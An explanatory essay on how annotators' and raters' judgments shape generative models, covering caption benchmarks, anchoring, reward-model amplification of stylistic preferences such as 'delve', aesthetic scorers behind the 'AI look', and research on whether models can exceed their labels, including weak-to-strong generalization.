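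The test also favours the trained version. GPT-4o wrote the prompts by summarising the five captions for videos in the project's own test set, so the prompts use the terms and level of detail that this version had learned. Someone who types "slow push towards her face" might see less benefit. The ratings cover whole prompts, so they don't show how much camera control improved. The paper gives selected examples of the dolly zoom and other camera effects.

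### The comparison with Gemini

According to the paper's abstract, the fine-tuned captioner outperforms Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its caption score is 18.2, against 5.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores measure overlap with captions the project's annotators approved under its rules. The fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of such captions, while Gemini received only a short instruction for each task.

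Suppose the reference is "The camera dollies in while zooming out" and Gemini's output is "The camera moves forward as the lens widens". Both describe the same shot, but the output gets almost no credit because the only phrase they share is "the camera".

Cen and colleagues defend the measure by showing that it ranks captions in the same order as human ratings with 95.4 per cent accuracy. But they tested it on the drafts and on captions they had deliberately filled with errors. The final captions are revisions of those drafts, so a draft that needed few changes shares many words with its final version. The reference was not revised from Gemini's new captions, so overlap may be a much poorer guide to their accuracy.

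They also asked GPT-4o whether each caption matched the reference and followed the instruction. The fine-tuned model scored 24.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro 9.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8.2. This judge can recognise a paraphrase, but it is given the two captions without the video, so it could mark Gemini down for mentioning something real that the reference leaves out.

Kulkarni found this effect in the traffic data, where an answer's score depended on how similar its meaning was to a reference answer. One reference answer described only one of three vehicles, and a model that did the same scored higher than a model that correctly reported all three. For some questions, answers with a false verdict averaged 0.57 and answers with a true verdict averaged 0.61.

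The results with damaged critiques also suggest that style plays a part. Qwen3-VL still scored 10.9, well above Gemini, when it trained with critiques that Gemini had invented without access to the videos. Those critiques can't have taught it to recognise more in a video. The final captions could have, but they also taught it the project's writing style.

The comparison therefore supports the narrower claim that a small model trained on the project's captions follows the project's rules better than Gemini does. That is useful for recaptioning, where consistent terms matter. To find out which model describes videos more accurately, outside experts would have to check both models' captions against the videos without knowing which model wrote them.

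### Whether a draft anchors the person checking it

People who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. One of CHAI's published examples may show this. A draft caption about four men with water balloons put one man on the far left and a second man to his right. The expert objected that the second man was to the left of the first. The final caption moves the second man but still puts the first "on the far left" with someone "to his left". Both phrases can be true only if the caption switches from the viewer's left to the man's own left. The project's annotators rated its final captions 5.0 out of 5 on average, a score that means a caption needs no changes.

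Anchoring matters most when it affects the reviewer too. If a model makes a mistake in 30 per cent of its drafts and an expert catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, 6 per cent of captions still contain one. A reviewer who independently catches 80 per cent of those reduces the figure to 1.2 per cent, but it stays at 6 per cent if the reviewer overlooks the same mistakes as the expert.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured anchoring directly. They recruited 410 people to label quotations from community discussions by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked alone, and others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The suggestions made people more confident and moved their labels significantly towards the model's, but didn't save time. People took 54 seconds per quotation without help and between 66 and 91 seconds with it, although those with help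 also had to rate the suggestions.

When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the correct answers, the models' measured performance rose significantly. Many of the quotations had several reasonable labels, so the rise doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. But it is a problem for any team that uses a model's suggestions to build the test for that model. Ananth and colleagues recommend using such suggestions to label gold-standard datasets faster.

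People accept more mistakes when correcting them takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct the wrong figures they flagged accepted more errors than those who only had to flag them. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

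CHAI creates a similar imbalance, because approving a draft is quicker than writing a critique. But its annotators, unlike those in the experiment, had passed difficult exams and could lose half their pay for poor work, and its reviewers earned more when they found mistakes. Beck and colleagues gave everyone a suggestion, so their experiment can't show whether people would have done better without one.

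According to earlier research, people who label from scratch tend to make random errors, while people who correct a model's labels leave more systematic ones, which agreement checks can miss.

Drafts can also help catch labels that annotators miss. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which studies what a sentence reveals about its speaker, annotators labelled more than 10,000 sentences by hand. The team later re-examined a set of sentences that focused on disagreements between the annotators and a language model. The labels the annotators had applied in this set were usually right, but for many labels they had missed about half of the cases. For example, the model had marked the speaker of "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a vegetarian, and the annotators hadn't. They probably missed a smaller share in the full dataset, because the re-examined set focused on disagreements, where omissions show up.

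To get this benefit without anchoring, *WhoSaidIt* has annotators record their own answer before they see the model's. In CHAI, people similarly label the camera primitives before the model drafts a caption. Having annotators write a full 400-word description first would be impractical, because they would then have no need for a draft. A team could instead add known mistakes to some drafts, such as a zoom described as a dolly shot, and count how many the expert and the reviewer each miss.

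## How raters' preferences become a style

An expert correcting a caption can check it against the clip, but a rater asked which of two outputs is better often has nothing to check against. Developers collect thousands of these choices, and a slight preference that the raters share can become a pattern that users notice in the model's outputs.

### From choices to rewards

A reward model gives each output a number, r. Developers fit these numbers to the raters' choices with the formula

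P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A and B have the same reward, the formula predicts that half the raters will choose each. If A's reward is 1 higher, the formula predicts that 73 per cent will choose A. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

A preference label doesn't show why a rater chose an output or how strong the preference was. If 55 of 100 raters choose output A over output B, all 100 may have found the decision close, or 55 may love A while 45 can't stand it. The reward model learns the same difference in score between A and B in both cases.

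Developers then tune the generator to earn high rewards. Without any restraint, it would end up producing the highest-scoring output for each prompt over and over again. They therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the generator moves away from its original behaviour, and maximise

average reward − b × KL(p, p_ref),

where p_ref is the original model, p is the tuned one, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The best possible result is proportional to

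p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/b).

The number b sets how close the tuned model stays to the original. The smaller b is, the more the rewards change the model. Direct preference optimisation aims for the same result without a separate reward model.

Suppose two answers are identical except that one says a result "underscores" a point where the other says "shows". Raters choose "underscores" 55 per cent of the time, so its reward is higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If b is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of "underscores" against "shows" by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that used to write "underscores" in 10 per cent of such sentences will now write it in 45 per cent.

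The table shows how much the odds rise for other preferences and other values of b:

| Raters who choose the wording | b = 0.5 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.2 times | 2.2 times | 5 times |
| 55% | 1.5 times | 7.4 times | 55 times |
| 60% | 2.3 times | 58 times | 3,300 times |

A rater's 55 per cent preference for a given wording would be hard to notice in 100 comparisons, because a rater with no preference has nearly a one in five chance of choosing that wording at least 55 times. Across 10,000 comparisons, a 55 to 45 split is far too large to be chance, and a reward model can learn it.

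These figures describe where training would end if it ran to completion with a perfect reward model. Real training usually stops earlier. A reward model may also reward the wrong feature, such as the word "underscores" when raters liked the formal tone around it.

### Where "delve" came from

"Delve" is the best-known habit of this kind. Juzek and Ward counted words in 26.7 million abstracts, mostly from biomedical papers, for *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). Between 2020 and 2024, "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words. It was one of 21 words that became much more common for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 used significantly more often than scientists did.

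One popular explanation, which the journalist Alex Hern put forward in the Guardian in 2024, is that AI companies hired raters in Africa, where "delve" is more common in formal English, and that these raters preferred answers that sounded like their own writing. There is better evidence that preference labels play some part than that the preference came from African raters.

Juzek and Ward tested how well two versions of Meta's Llama 2 predicted the words in abstracts. The base version's average uncertainty per word was 1.633 for abstracts by ChatGPT and 1.616 for abstracts by people. For the version with post-training, it was 0.886 for ChatGPT's abstracts and 1.051 for people's. Something in post-training therefore favours ChatGPT's kind of writing, but it may not be the preference labels, because post-training also includes fine-tuning on sample answers.

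They also asked 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts of the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants chose the version without these words about 58 per cent of the time, a significant difference. In the other pairs, they very slightly preferred the version with the words, which may be due to chance.

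Juzek and Ward suspect that participants had become wary of "delve" because they associated it with AI. If so, the experiment can't show what raters thought of the word before ChatGPT made it notorious. Participants may also have disliked the abstracts because ChatGPT had to include the chosen words even where they didn't suit the text.

In their next study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Llama 3.2, one with post-training and one without, continue the same 9,853 abstracts. They noted which words were more common in the post-trained version, such as "secondly", which was 17 times as frequent. They then generated pairs of abstracts, one with many of these words and one with few, and left out any abstract that contained "delve" or another of the original 21 words.

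The researchers recruited 400 raters, 90 per cent from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Almost half failed checks for attention, speed or completeness, which left 4,039 ratings. The abstract with more of the words won 52.4 per cent of the time. At b = 0.1, a preference of that size would multiply the odds by about 2.6, although this applies to several words together, not to each one.

Even this small preference is less certain than it looks. It is highly significant in a simple test that treats every rating as independent. Juzek and Ward say that a second analysis, which allows for differences between raters and between abstracts, confirms the result. But the significance level they report compares the average with zero rather than with 50 per cent, which would mean no preference. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4 per cent is only 1.5 standard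 errors above 50.

"Nuanced", the word that had increased most in Llama's writing, is a further problem. Raters chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent for the other pairs. People may have tired of the word, as they did of "delve", or its rise may have had another cause.

Neither experiment tests the claim about Africa. The participants in the earlier one were Indian, and the later one excluded "delve" and had no comparison group of American or British raters, who might have made the same choices. Juzek and Ward suggest that age could matter, since raters tend to be young and almost all the overused words were already spreading before ChatGPT. Raters who have to skim unfamiliar text may also treat certain words as a sign of quality.

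Evidence about dialect is thin too. Juzek and Ward searched samples of several varieties of English, most of about a million words, and found that the 21 words weren't especially common in any of them. In a collection of written Nigerian English, "delve" appeared 5 times in about 400,000 words, four times the American rate, but one or two writers could account for all five uses.

The pattern also appears outside English. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that Juzek compared GPT-4.1's writing with human text in 34 languages and found that the model overused a verb meaning "emphasise" in 24 of them. An African variety of English can't explain this directly, though a model might transfer a pattern from English to other languages.

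Preference tuning may also spread sentence patterns. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that it makes models overuse sentences that deny one thing to assert another. But the paper infers this from research on single words and does not compare models before and after tuning.

### Two Llamas and the closure of Remotasks

Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for signs of Nigerian raters in Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, and Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Remotasks shut out workers in Nigeria between the two releases. If Nigerians had helped tune only Llama 2, their style might appear in that model but not in Llama 3.1.

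Chooi had base and tuned versions of both models answer the same prompts and counted every pair of neighbouring words in their answers. Chooi then compared these counts with a collection of Nigerian English and one of American English, using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if two texts use word pairs in identical proportions and 1 if they have none in common.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English | Difference |
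|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The difference grew when Meta tuned Llama 2 and shrank when it tuned Llama 3.1. Tuning moved both models away from both Nigerian and American English. Chooi describes Llama 2 as moving towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 as moving away, but Llama 2 became closer only in relative terms, because it moved further from American English.

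The tuned Llama 2 also avoided contractions, writing "it is" where Llama 3.1 wrote "it's". Chooi links this to the high status of formal English in Nigeria, and argues that a general drift towards formality would have affected both models. However, Meta may have wanted Llama 3.1 to sound more conversational. Chooi also cites a survey in which 87 per cent of students at a Nigerian college used contractions in their writing.

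The involvement of Nigerian annotators is an inference, as no record shows that they rated answers for Llama 2. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, which owns Remotasks, partly because Meta later bought 49 per cent of Scale AI. Other parts of post-training also changed between the two models, and comparing only these two can't separate the effects of each change.

The two collections of English differ in subject as well as dialect. Even the base models, which no rater had influenced, were closer to the Nigerian texts than to the American ones. Some of the word pairs that Chooi found typical of the American texts and the tuned Llama 3.1, such as "I was" and "and then", could reflect more storytelling in the American collection. Chooi acknowledges that subject matter might explain the result better than dialect does.

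The counts for "delve" itself are too small for Chooi to draw a firm conclusion. The word occurs 7 times in the tuned Llama 2's answers and 12 times in the tuned Llama 3.1's, with more than 200,000 words in each set. The base models used it once and twice, respectively. The proportional increase is therefore slightly larger for Llama 2, but Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian raters, uses the word more.

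A proper test of the idea would have raters from two countries tune copies of the same base model, with everything else held constant. A simpler check would compare Kenyan and Philippine English. Remotasks closed to Kenyan workers but not to Filipino ones, so if the idea is right, Kenyan English should show the same change as Nigerian English, and Philippine English should not.

### The taste behind an aesthetic score

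Image generators have a recognisable style, the "AI look", which *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur. The article quotes Krea, a company that had just released the image model FLUX.1 Krea with Black Forest Labs. Krea blamed the look on aesthetic scores that favour certain pictures and on preference data that mixes incompatible tastes.

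Aesthetic scores can shape a model before any preference tuning, because developers use them to choose training images. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which helped to select images for early versions of Stable Diffusion, estimates the score people would give a picture on a scale of 1 to 10. Krea found it strongly biased towards women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and brightness.

An independent audit by Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, supports part of this. Pictures whose captions mentioned women were more likely to score at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. The audit also found a strong preference for realism. Of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic city scenes, 208 reached the threshold, compared with one of 762 Picassos and none of 4,968 abstract paintings.

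Only 177 of 249,351 images from the collection of New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art scored that highly, and 60 of them were Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's departments of African, Islamic or Egyptian art. Part of this gap is probably because those departments contain many three-dimensional pieces and the predictor gives higher scores to flat pictures.

The ratings behind the predictor came from a narrow group. About 60 per cent of its training images were photographs from an English-language contest website. Another 34 per cent were AI-generated pictures rated by enthusiasts, 50 of whom supplied 87 per cent of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the rest. Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of LAION, gave the three sets equal weight because this suited his "subjective taste".

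The contest voters had also answered a different question, which was how good a photograph was for a theme such as skyscapes, so their marks aren't comparable between themes. The researchers who collected these votes kept the full spread of marks for each picture and noticed that voters disagreed most about unconventional pictures. Taylor and colleagues point out that the predictor learned only from the averages.

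### How pooled tastes produce a look that nobody chose

Krea objects to pooling people's preferences on matters of taste. It argues that if one person loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a model tuned on both sets of preferences will please neither person. It accepts that large, varied data helps with goals that have a right answer, such as drawing hands or spelling words correctly.

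The reward formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a third of raters like fashion photography best, a third minimalist drawings and a third grainy street scenes. Everyone's second choice is a bright, polished portrait, and each rater likes the remaining two styles equally. Two-thirds of raters then choose the portrait over any one of the three styles, so its reward is higher by log 2. With b = 0.1, tuning multiplies the portrait's odds against each style by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the portrait becomes the model's default even though it is nobody's favourite.

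Krea instead tuned a model towards one deliberate taste. Its partner company announced the model in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, calling it "opinionated" and saying that it overcomes the AI look. Black Forest Labs also says that the model matches one of the company's own closed systems in human preference tests, but publishes no figures. Both companies are describing their own product, and neither tested separately how much aesthetic scores and pooled preferences contribute to the AI look.

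Krea changed how it selected training images for its next model, released in 2026. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues report using aesthetic and quality scores in pre-training only to discard extremely poor images, never to show the model more of the high-scoring ones. They argue that blur can be a deliberate artistic choice, and that even an undesirable picture can be useful if its caption describes it accurately, because the model then learns what to avoid when asked. They also removed AI-generated images because they found that even small amounts biased the model's output.

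This policy covers only the early stages. Lee and colleagues later fine-tuned Krea 2 on a small, hand-picked set of highly aesthetic images. They then trained an aesthetic reward model on preference labels from people inside the company. The model should therefore still be able to produce a wide range of styles, but its default style reflects the taste of the people who made it.

They also report a failure similar to the one in the arithmetic above. Krea 2 uses a language model to expand short prompts, and rewards for attractive images could push that model towards a single safe style. The developers added a reward for variety among the images from each prompt. When they reduced its weight too far, the variety quickly disappeared.

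### When a user asks for an ugly picture

A polished default does little harm if users can get something else by asking. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether users can in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add features that raters usually score low, such as blur, poor lighting, clashing colours or an oppressive mood. Image generators then made images from each caption with and without the additions.

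The researchers gave several reward models each pair of pictures along with the altered prompt. A reward model that follows the prompt should score the deliberately unattractive picture higher. A large vision-language model had labelled which picture matched the prompt better, and its labels agreed well with people's. For comparison, the researchers also tested BLIP and CLIP, which match pictures with text and aren't trained on preferences.

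| Scoring model | Chose the picture that matched the request |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

HPSv3 did worse than guessing, even though the requests could be understood well enough for much simpler models to tell which picture matched. Guo and colleagues go too far in concluding that reward models in general perform "very poorly" on this task, because PickScore and HPS did about as well as GPT-5-Chat, which scored 85.3 per cent.

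HPSv3 was particularly inaccurate when scoring unhappy faces. The researchers made a picture of a happy person and edited only the expression. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 gave the angry version the higher score 19 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for BLIP. For sadness, the figures were 44 and 95 per cent.

HPSv3's training data may explain part of this. According to Guo and colleagues, its raters had to agree with professional artists 80 per cent of the time, and its developers used only pairs on which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95 per cent. Filtering for agreement would be sensible if the question had a correct answer, such as whether a shot is a dolly or a zoom, but when raters are judging taste, it removes the pictures that some people love and others dislike.

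To test real photographs, the researchers chose 2,928 from the contest website that supplied most of the LAION predictor's training images. All had features such as blur or extreme exposure that a language model judged intentional, though a few may have been ordinary mistakes. A generator made a clean version of each scene from a prompt that left out the style. HPSv3 scored the clean versions 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the scoring prompt included the style.

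Generators can pick up the same bias. Developers tuned DanceFlux, a version of the Flux generator, with HPSv2.1 and a CLIP score for following the prompt. In about 64 per cent of cases, its picture for the altered prompt fitted the request no better than its picture for the ordinary one. It drew happy faces well but often returned neutral or cheerful ones when prompted for anger, fear or sadness.

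FLUX.1 Krea followed the altered prompts better than the other Flux models, which gives Krea's argument some outside support. But it started from a different, less processed version of Flux, so choosing a single taste may not be the reason. A version of Stable Diffusion tuned with PickScore also made more conventionally attractive pictures than its base model, but was not significantly less likely to move towards the altered prompt. The damage seems to depend on which scores a developer uses and how strongly they tune the model towards them.

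### Misjudging a style and disliking it

Suppose a prompt asks for a grainy photograph, and 60 of 100 raters choose a smooth picture over a grainy one. Some may not know what film grain looks like and think the smooth picture has it, an error much like an annotator mislabelling a style. Others may recognise the grain but choose the smooth picture because they prefer smooth pictures, which is not a mistake.

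Both groups of raters give the reward model the same label. The smooth picture's reward is higher by log(60/40), or about 0.4, so at b = 0.1 its odds are multiplied by about 58. Someone who types "grainy" will get a smooth picture whether the raters were ignorant or just had different tastes.

Training can help a rater who can't recognise grain, but it won't change the mind of one who dislikes it. Marking that preference as an error would be wrong, so the team needs to change the question instead.

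A developer can ask raters which picture follows the request better and which one they like more, then use the answers to train separate rewards. Lee and colleagues do something similar for Krea 2 by breaking each prompt into requirements that a model can check, and scoring these separately from general attractiveness. The developer still has to decide how much each reward counts. If attractiveness counts for too much, the generator may ignore a request for grain even though every rater recognised the grain.

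Raters can hardly judge whether a picture follows a prompt for a "beautiful" portrait without using their personal taste. For such prompts, the developer has to decide whose taste to use.

### Whose taste should count

One answer is to choose a single style and be open about it. An art director or a small team can give consistent judgements, so the model won't drift towards a style that is everyone's second choice. Users who dislike the result can try a model with a different look. The article on opinionated models predicts that animation studios and production houses will build models this way for their own use.

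The LAION predictor also depended heavily on one person's taste. Much of the trouble began when other developers used its scores as a general measure of quality. Users can avoid one model's deliberate style only if rival models haven't learned from the same scorer.

The case for a broad average is that most people type a short prompt and want a picture they will probably like. Guo and colleagues consider this objection to their view, and the argument that many of the features they tested are technical flaws. They reply that only lack of clarity might count as a flaw, and that photographers use even that on purpose. A model can also serve the majority by default without ignoring a minority's explicit requests. Guo and colleagues note that Google's Nano Banana makes conventionally attractive pictures and also follows requests for unattractive ones.

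A broad average also depends on who takes part. Much of the criticism of "delve" came from Europe and North America, while many of the people who rate answers live elsewhere. Juzek and Ward argue that whether the overused words are a failure depends on whose preferences a model should reflect. A reader who finds "delve" irritating is no more right than a rater who finds it well written. But if the aim is to please users, raters whose tastes differ from theirs are a poor guide, wherever those raters live.

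Developers could instead leave the choice to the user. In a poster for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Guo and colleagues call for a setting that controls how strongly general preferences affect the picture. In the formula for tuning, this would mean replacing r(x)/b with s × r(x)/b, where the user chooses s. Raising s from 0 to 1 would move the output from that of the original model to that of the fully tuned one. Krea offers a cruder version of this choice by releasing Krea 2's base model alongside a finished one, but using the base model well takes skill.

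A strength setting doesn't specify which style the user wants, and words may not be enough to describe it. Krea 2 therefore lets users supply one or more reference images, set how strongly each affects the result, and mix several styles. Someone who can't name a kind of grain can supply a photograph that has it. This also avoids some labelling mistakes, because the request no longer depends on what annotators thought "grainy" meant.

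Reference images bring back the problem of defining style. If the reference shows a woman in a red coat, the model has to determine whether the red belongs to the style or only to the coat. Lee and colleagues say one of the most common failures was subjects from the reference appearing in the new picture. They trained the system without labelled examples of style transfer and then improved it with preference labels, so raters still had to judge whether two different pictures shared a style.

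## Whether a model can exceed its labels

A user who types the name of a style, instead of supplying a reference image, depends on what the model learned to associate with that name. The claim that a model can reproduce a named property only as its annotators understood it rests on three premises:

1. What the model knows about the property comes from its labels.
2. Errors in those labels pass into the model.
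3. Nothing else in training corrects them.

If all three premises are true, a video generator can't respond to the word "dolly" more accurately than its annotators applied it. Each premise is false in some cases. A false premise removes the reason to expect a limit, but it doesn't show that a model will do better than its labels.

### What a model knows before it gets the labels

A large language model has usually trained on a great deal of text about a subject before anyone gives it labels for a task. It may already distinguish formal prose from casual prose, so the labels only have to attach a name to the difference. (Counting all that earlier text as labels would rescue the premise, but the limit would then depend on everyone who ever wrote about the subject, not on the annotators.)

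Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested how well a model could do with no outside labels at all. Their method gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, then has the model label the rest one at a time and revise earlier answers. It searches for a set of labels with a high score on

U = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

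where yᵢ is the label on example xᵢ and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which tends to happen when all the labels follow one concept that the model already has. The second part stops it from giving every example the same label, since two different answers to a sum can't both be right.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced. On school mathematics and common misconceptions, this worked as well as fine-tuning on correct labels. On judging which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and harmless, it worked better than fine-tuning on crowdworkers' labels.

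One of their tests is close to judging prose style. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to decide which the man had written. Five annotators gave perfectly consistent answers, but only 60 per cent of those answers were right. Without the annotators' labels, the model was right 80 per cent of the time, the same as with correct labels. It did much worse when the researchers prompted it with the annotators' labels.

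The method fails when the model has no reason to connect the name with the property. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in its training linked a poem's quality with mentioning the sun, and only labels could have supplied that link.

Prior knowledge can also lead a model to the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used political statements that differed in two unrelated ways, truth and left-right leaning. Most methods did well when the prompt asked about political leaning and badly when it asked about truth, because leaning was the more prominent difference to the model. The researchers tried methods that use no labels and methods that learn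 from labels on an easier task, and none was reliable.

Camera movement could have the same problem. A subject growing larger is probably more prominent in a clip than parallax, so a model's prior knowledge might reinforce the annotators' mistake. Qwen2.5-VL was also poor at recognising zooms before Lin and colleagues trained it, so their labels had to teach it what a zoom looks like as well as what it is called.

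How many labels a model needs depends on what it already knows. A few hundred labelled frames were enough for Ananth and colleagues' cartoon characters. Wen and colleagues built a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet without any human labels. On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that the supervision in such cases comes from the pre-trained model, which acts as a prior, an initial estimate of which answers belong together. The information still comes from data, but from much more data than the annotators provided.

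### Mistakes that cancel

A model that learns only from flawed examples can still do better than the people who produced them. The best-known demonstration is *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which trained small language models on records of online chess games. Three models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They learned to predict the next character in the record of a game, without being given the rules or any ratings.

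Such a model learns to imitate the mixture of players. If k players choose moves y in position x with probabilities f₁(y|x) to f_k(y|x), it learns their average,

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x).

Sampling from this average can't beat the best player, because its expected reward is the average of the players' rewards. Lowering the sampling temperature changes this. At temperature τ, the usual procedure raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

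Suppose 40 per cent of players find the right move in some position, and the rest divide equally among three blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the right move 40 per cent of the time. At 0.25 it does so 84 per cent of the time, and near zero it almost always does. Lowering the temperature favours the most common move, as a vote among the players would.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weaker players, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

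The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model can surpass its players only if their errors differ. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes occasional random blunders, whereas players rated 1500 may share the weaknesses that separate them from players rated 2000. In line with this, the games that included stronger players showed less variety in their moves. If most players make the same mistake in a position, a model at low temperature will make it nearly every time. Guidance in diffusion models has a similar strength and weakness.

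Zhang and colleagues say their result shows only that a model can remove errors, and is no evidence that it can find solutions beyond human experts. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described two further ways for a model to surpass its sources. They also tested the removal of independent errors by simulating 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts about an invented world and held random false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. But they point out that real non-experts often share the same misconceptions.

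A model can still learn the right answer if people write more about what they know. For two experts a and b, this requires

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where r is how well each expert answers question x, and g is the share of the writing about x that comes from each. On the open web, music historians probably write more than other people about what "Baroque" means. But a labelling platform that assigns clips at random makes the two shares equal, so the expression is zero even if one annotator is a film editor and the other a beginner. Ordinary web text may therefore be a better guide to some terms than labels that a developer has paid for.

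A model can also combine facts that no single source knew together. If one expert knows who directed a film and another knows where that director was born, the model may be able to give the birthplace of the film's director. This helps with new combinations of known properties, but not if every source misunderstands one of those properties.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

When a capable model learns from a less capable one, it brings prior knowledge to labels that contain errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this arrangement at OpenAI to study how people might supervise models more able than themselves. They had a small model stand in for the human supervisor and label examples, then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels.

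They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − teacher) / (same model with correct labels − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60 and a model trained on correct labels scores 90, a student that scores 75 has recovered half of the gap between them, and a student that scores 60 has recovered none.

On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers also rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. But on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent. That task is the closest of the three kinds in the study to judging a style. (The other was chess puzzles, with mixed results.)

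In these experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. But when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on chatbot preferences often rose early in training and then fell, even before it had seen every example once. At first the labels seem to bring out what the student already knows, but with more training it starts to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect that a student with unlimited examples would copy its teacher perfectly.

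The kind of error in the labels matters as much as the number of errors. In one experiment, researchers compared two equally accurate sets of labels, one with random errors and the other with errors the student could predict from the information it had. The student was far more accurate than the random-error labels but hardly improved on the predictable ones. In a more extreme test, the researchers added the teacher's answer to every question, so the student could easily copy it. The share of the gap the student recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

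Annotators who call a shot a dolly whenever the subject grows larger make a predictable mistake. A video generator could easily learn their rule, and a larger generator might learn it faster.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain this difference mathematically for simple models whose predictions depend linearly on their labels. They prove that such a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out others. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A developer can't tell from the accuracy of the labels alone which case applies.

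Comparing several teachers doesn't solve the problem. If f is the truth and eⱼ is the error of teacher j, the teacher's labels are f + eⱼ. But

f + eⱼ = (f + h) + (eⱼ − h)

for any h, so the same labels also fit a different truth, with a different error that all the teachers share. Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabelled data can settle the matter in general.

Other theory describes when a student can improve on its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that in some simple networks the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with a tenth of the error would produce a student with about a hundredth. Under other conditions, the same networks don't improve at all. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026)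 analyses a version of linear regression in which the student beats its teacher only with a moderate number of labels, because too few give it too little information and too many pass on the teacher's noise.

According to *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a student model can filter out its teacher's random variation, but features that the teacher can't represent at all limit how well the student can perform. *Trust Functions* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier research, which found that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows those mistakes to be corrected.

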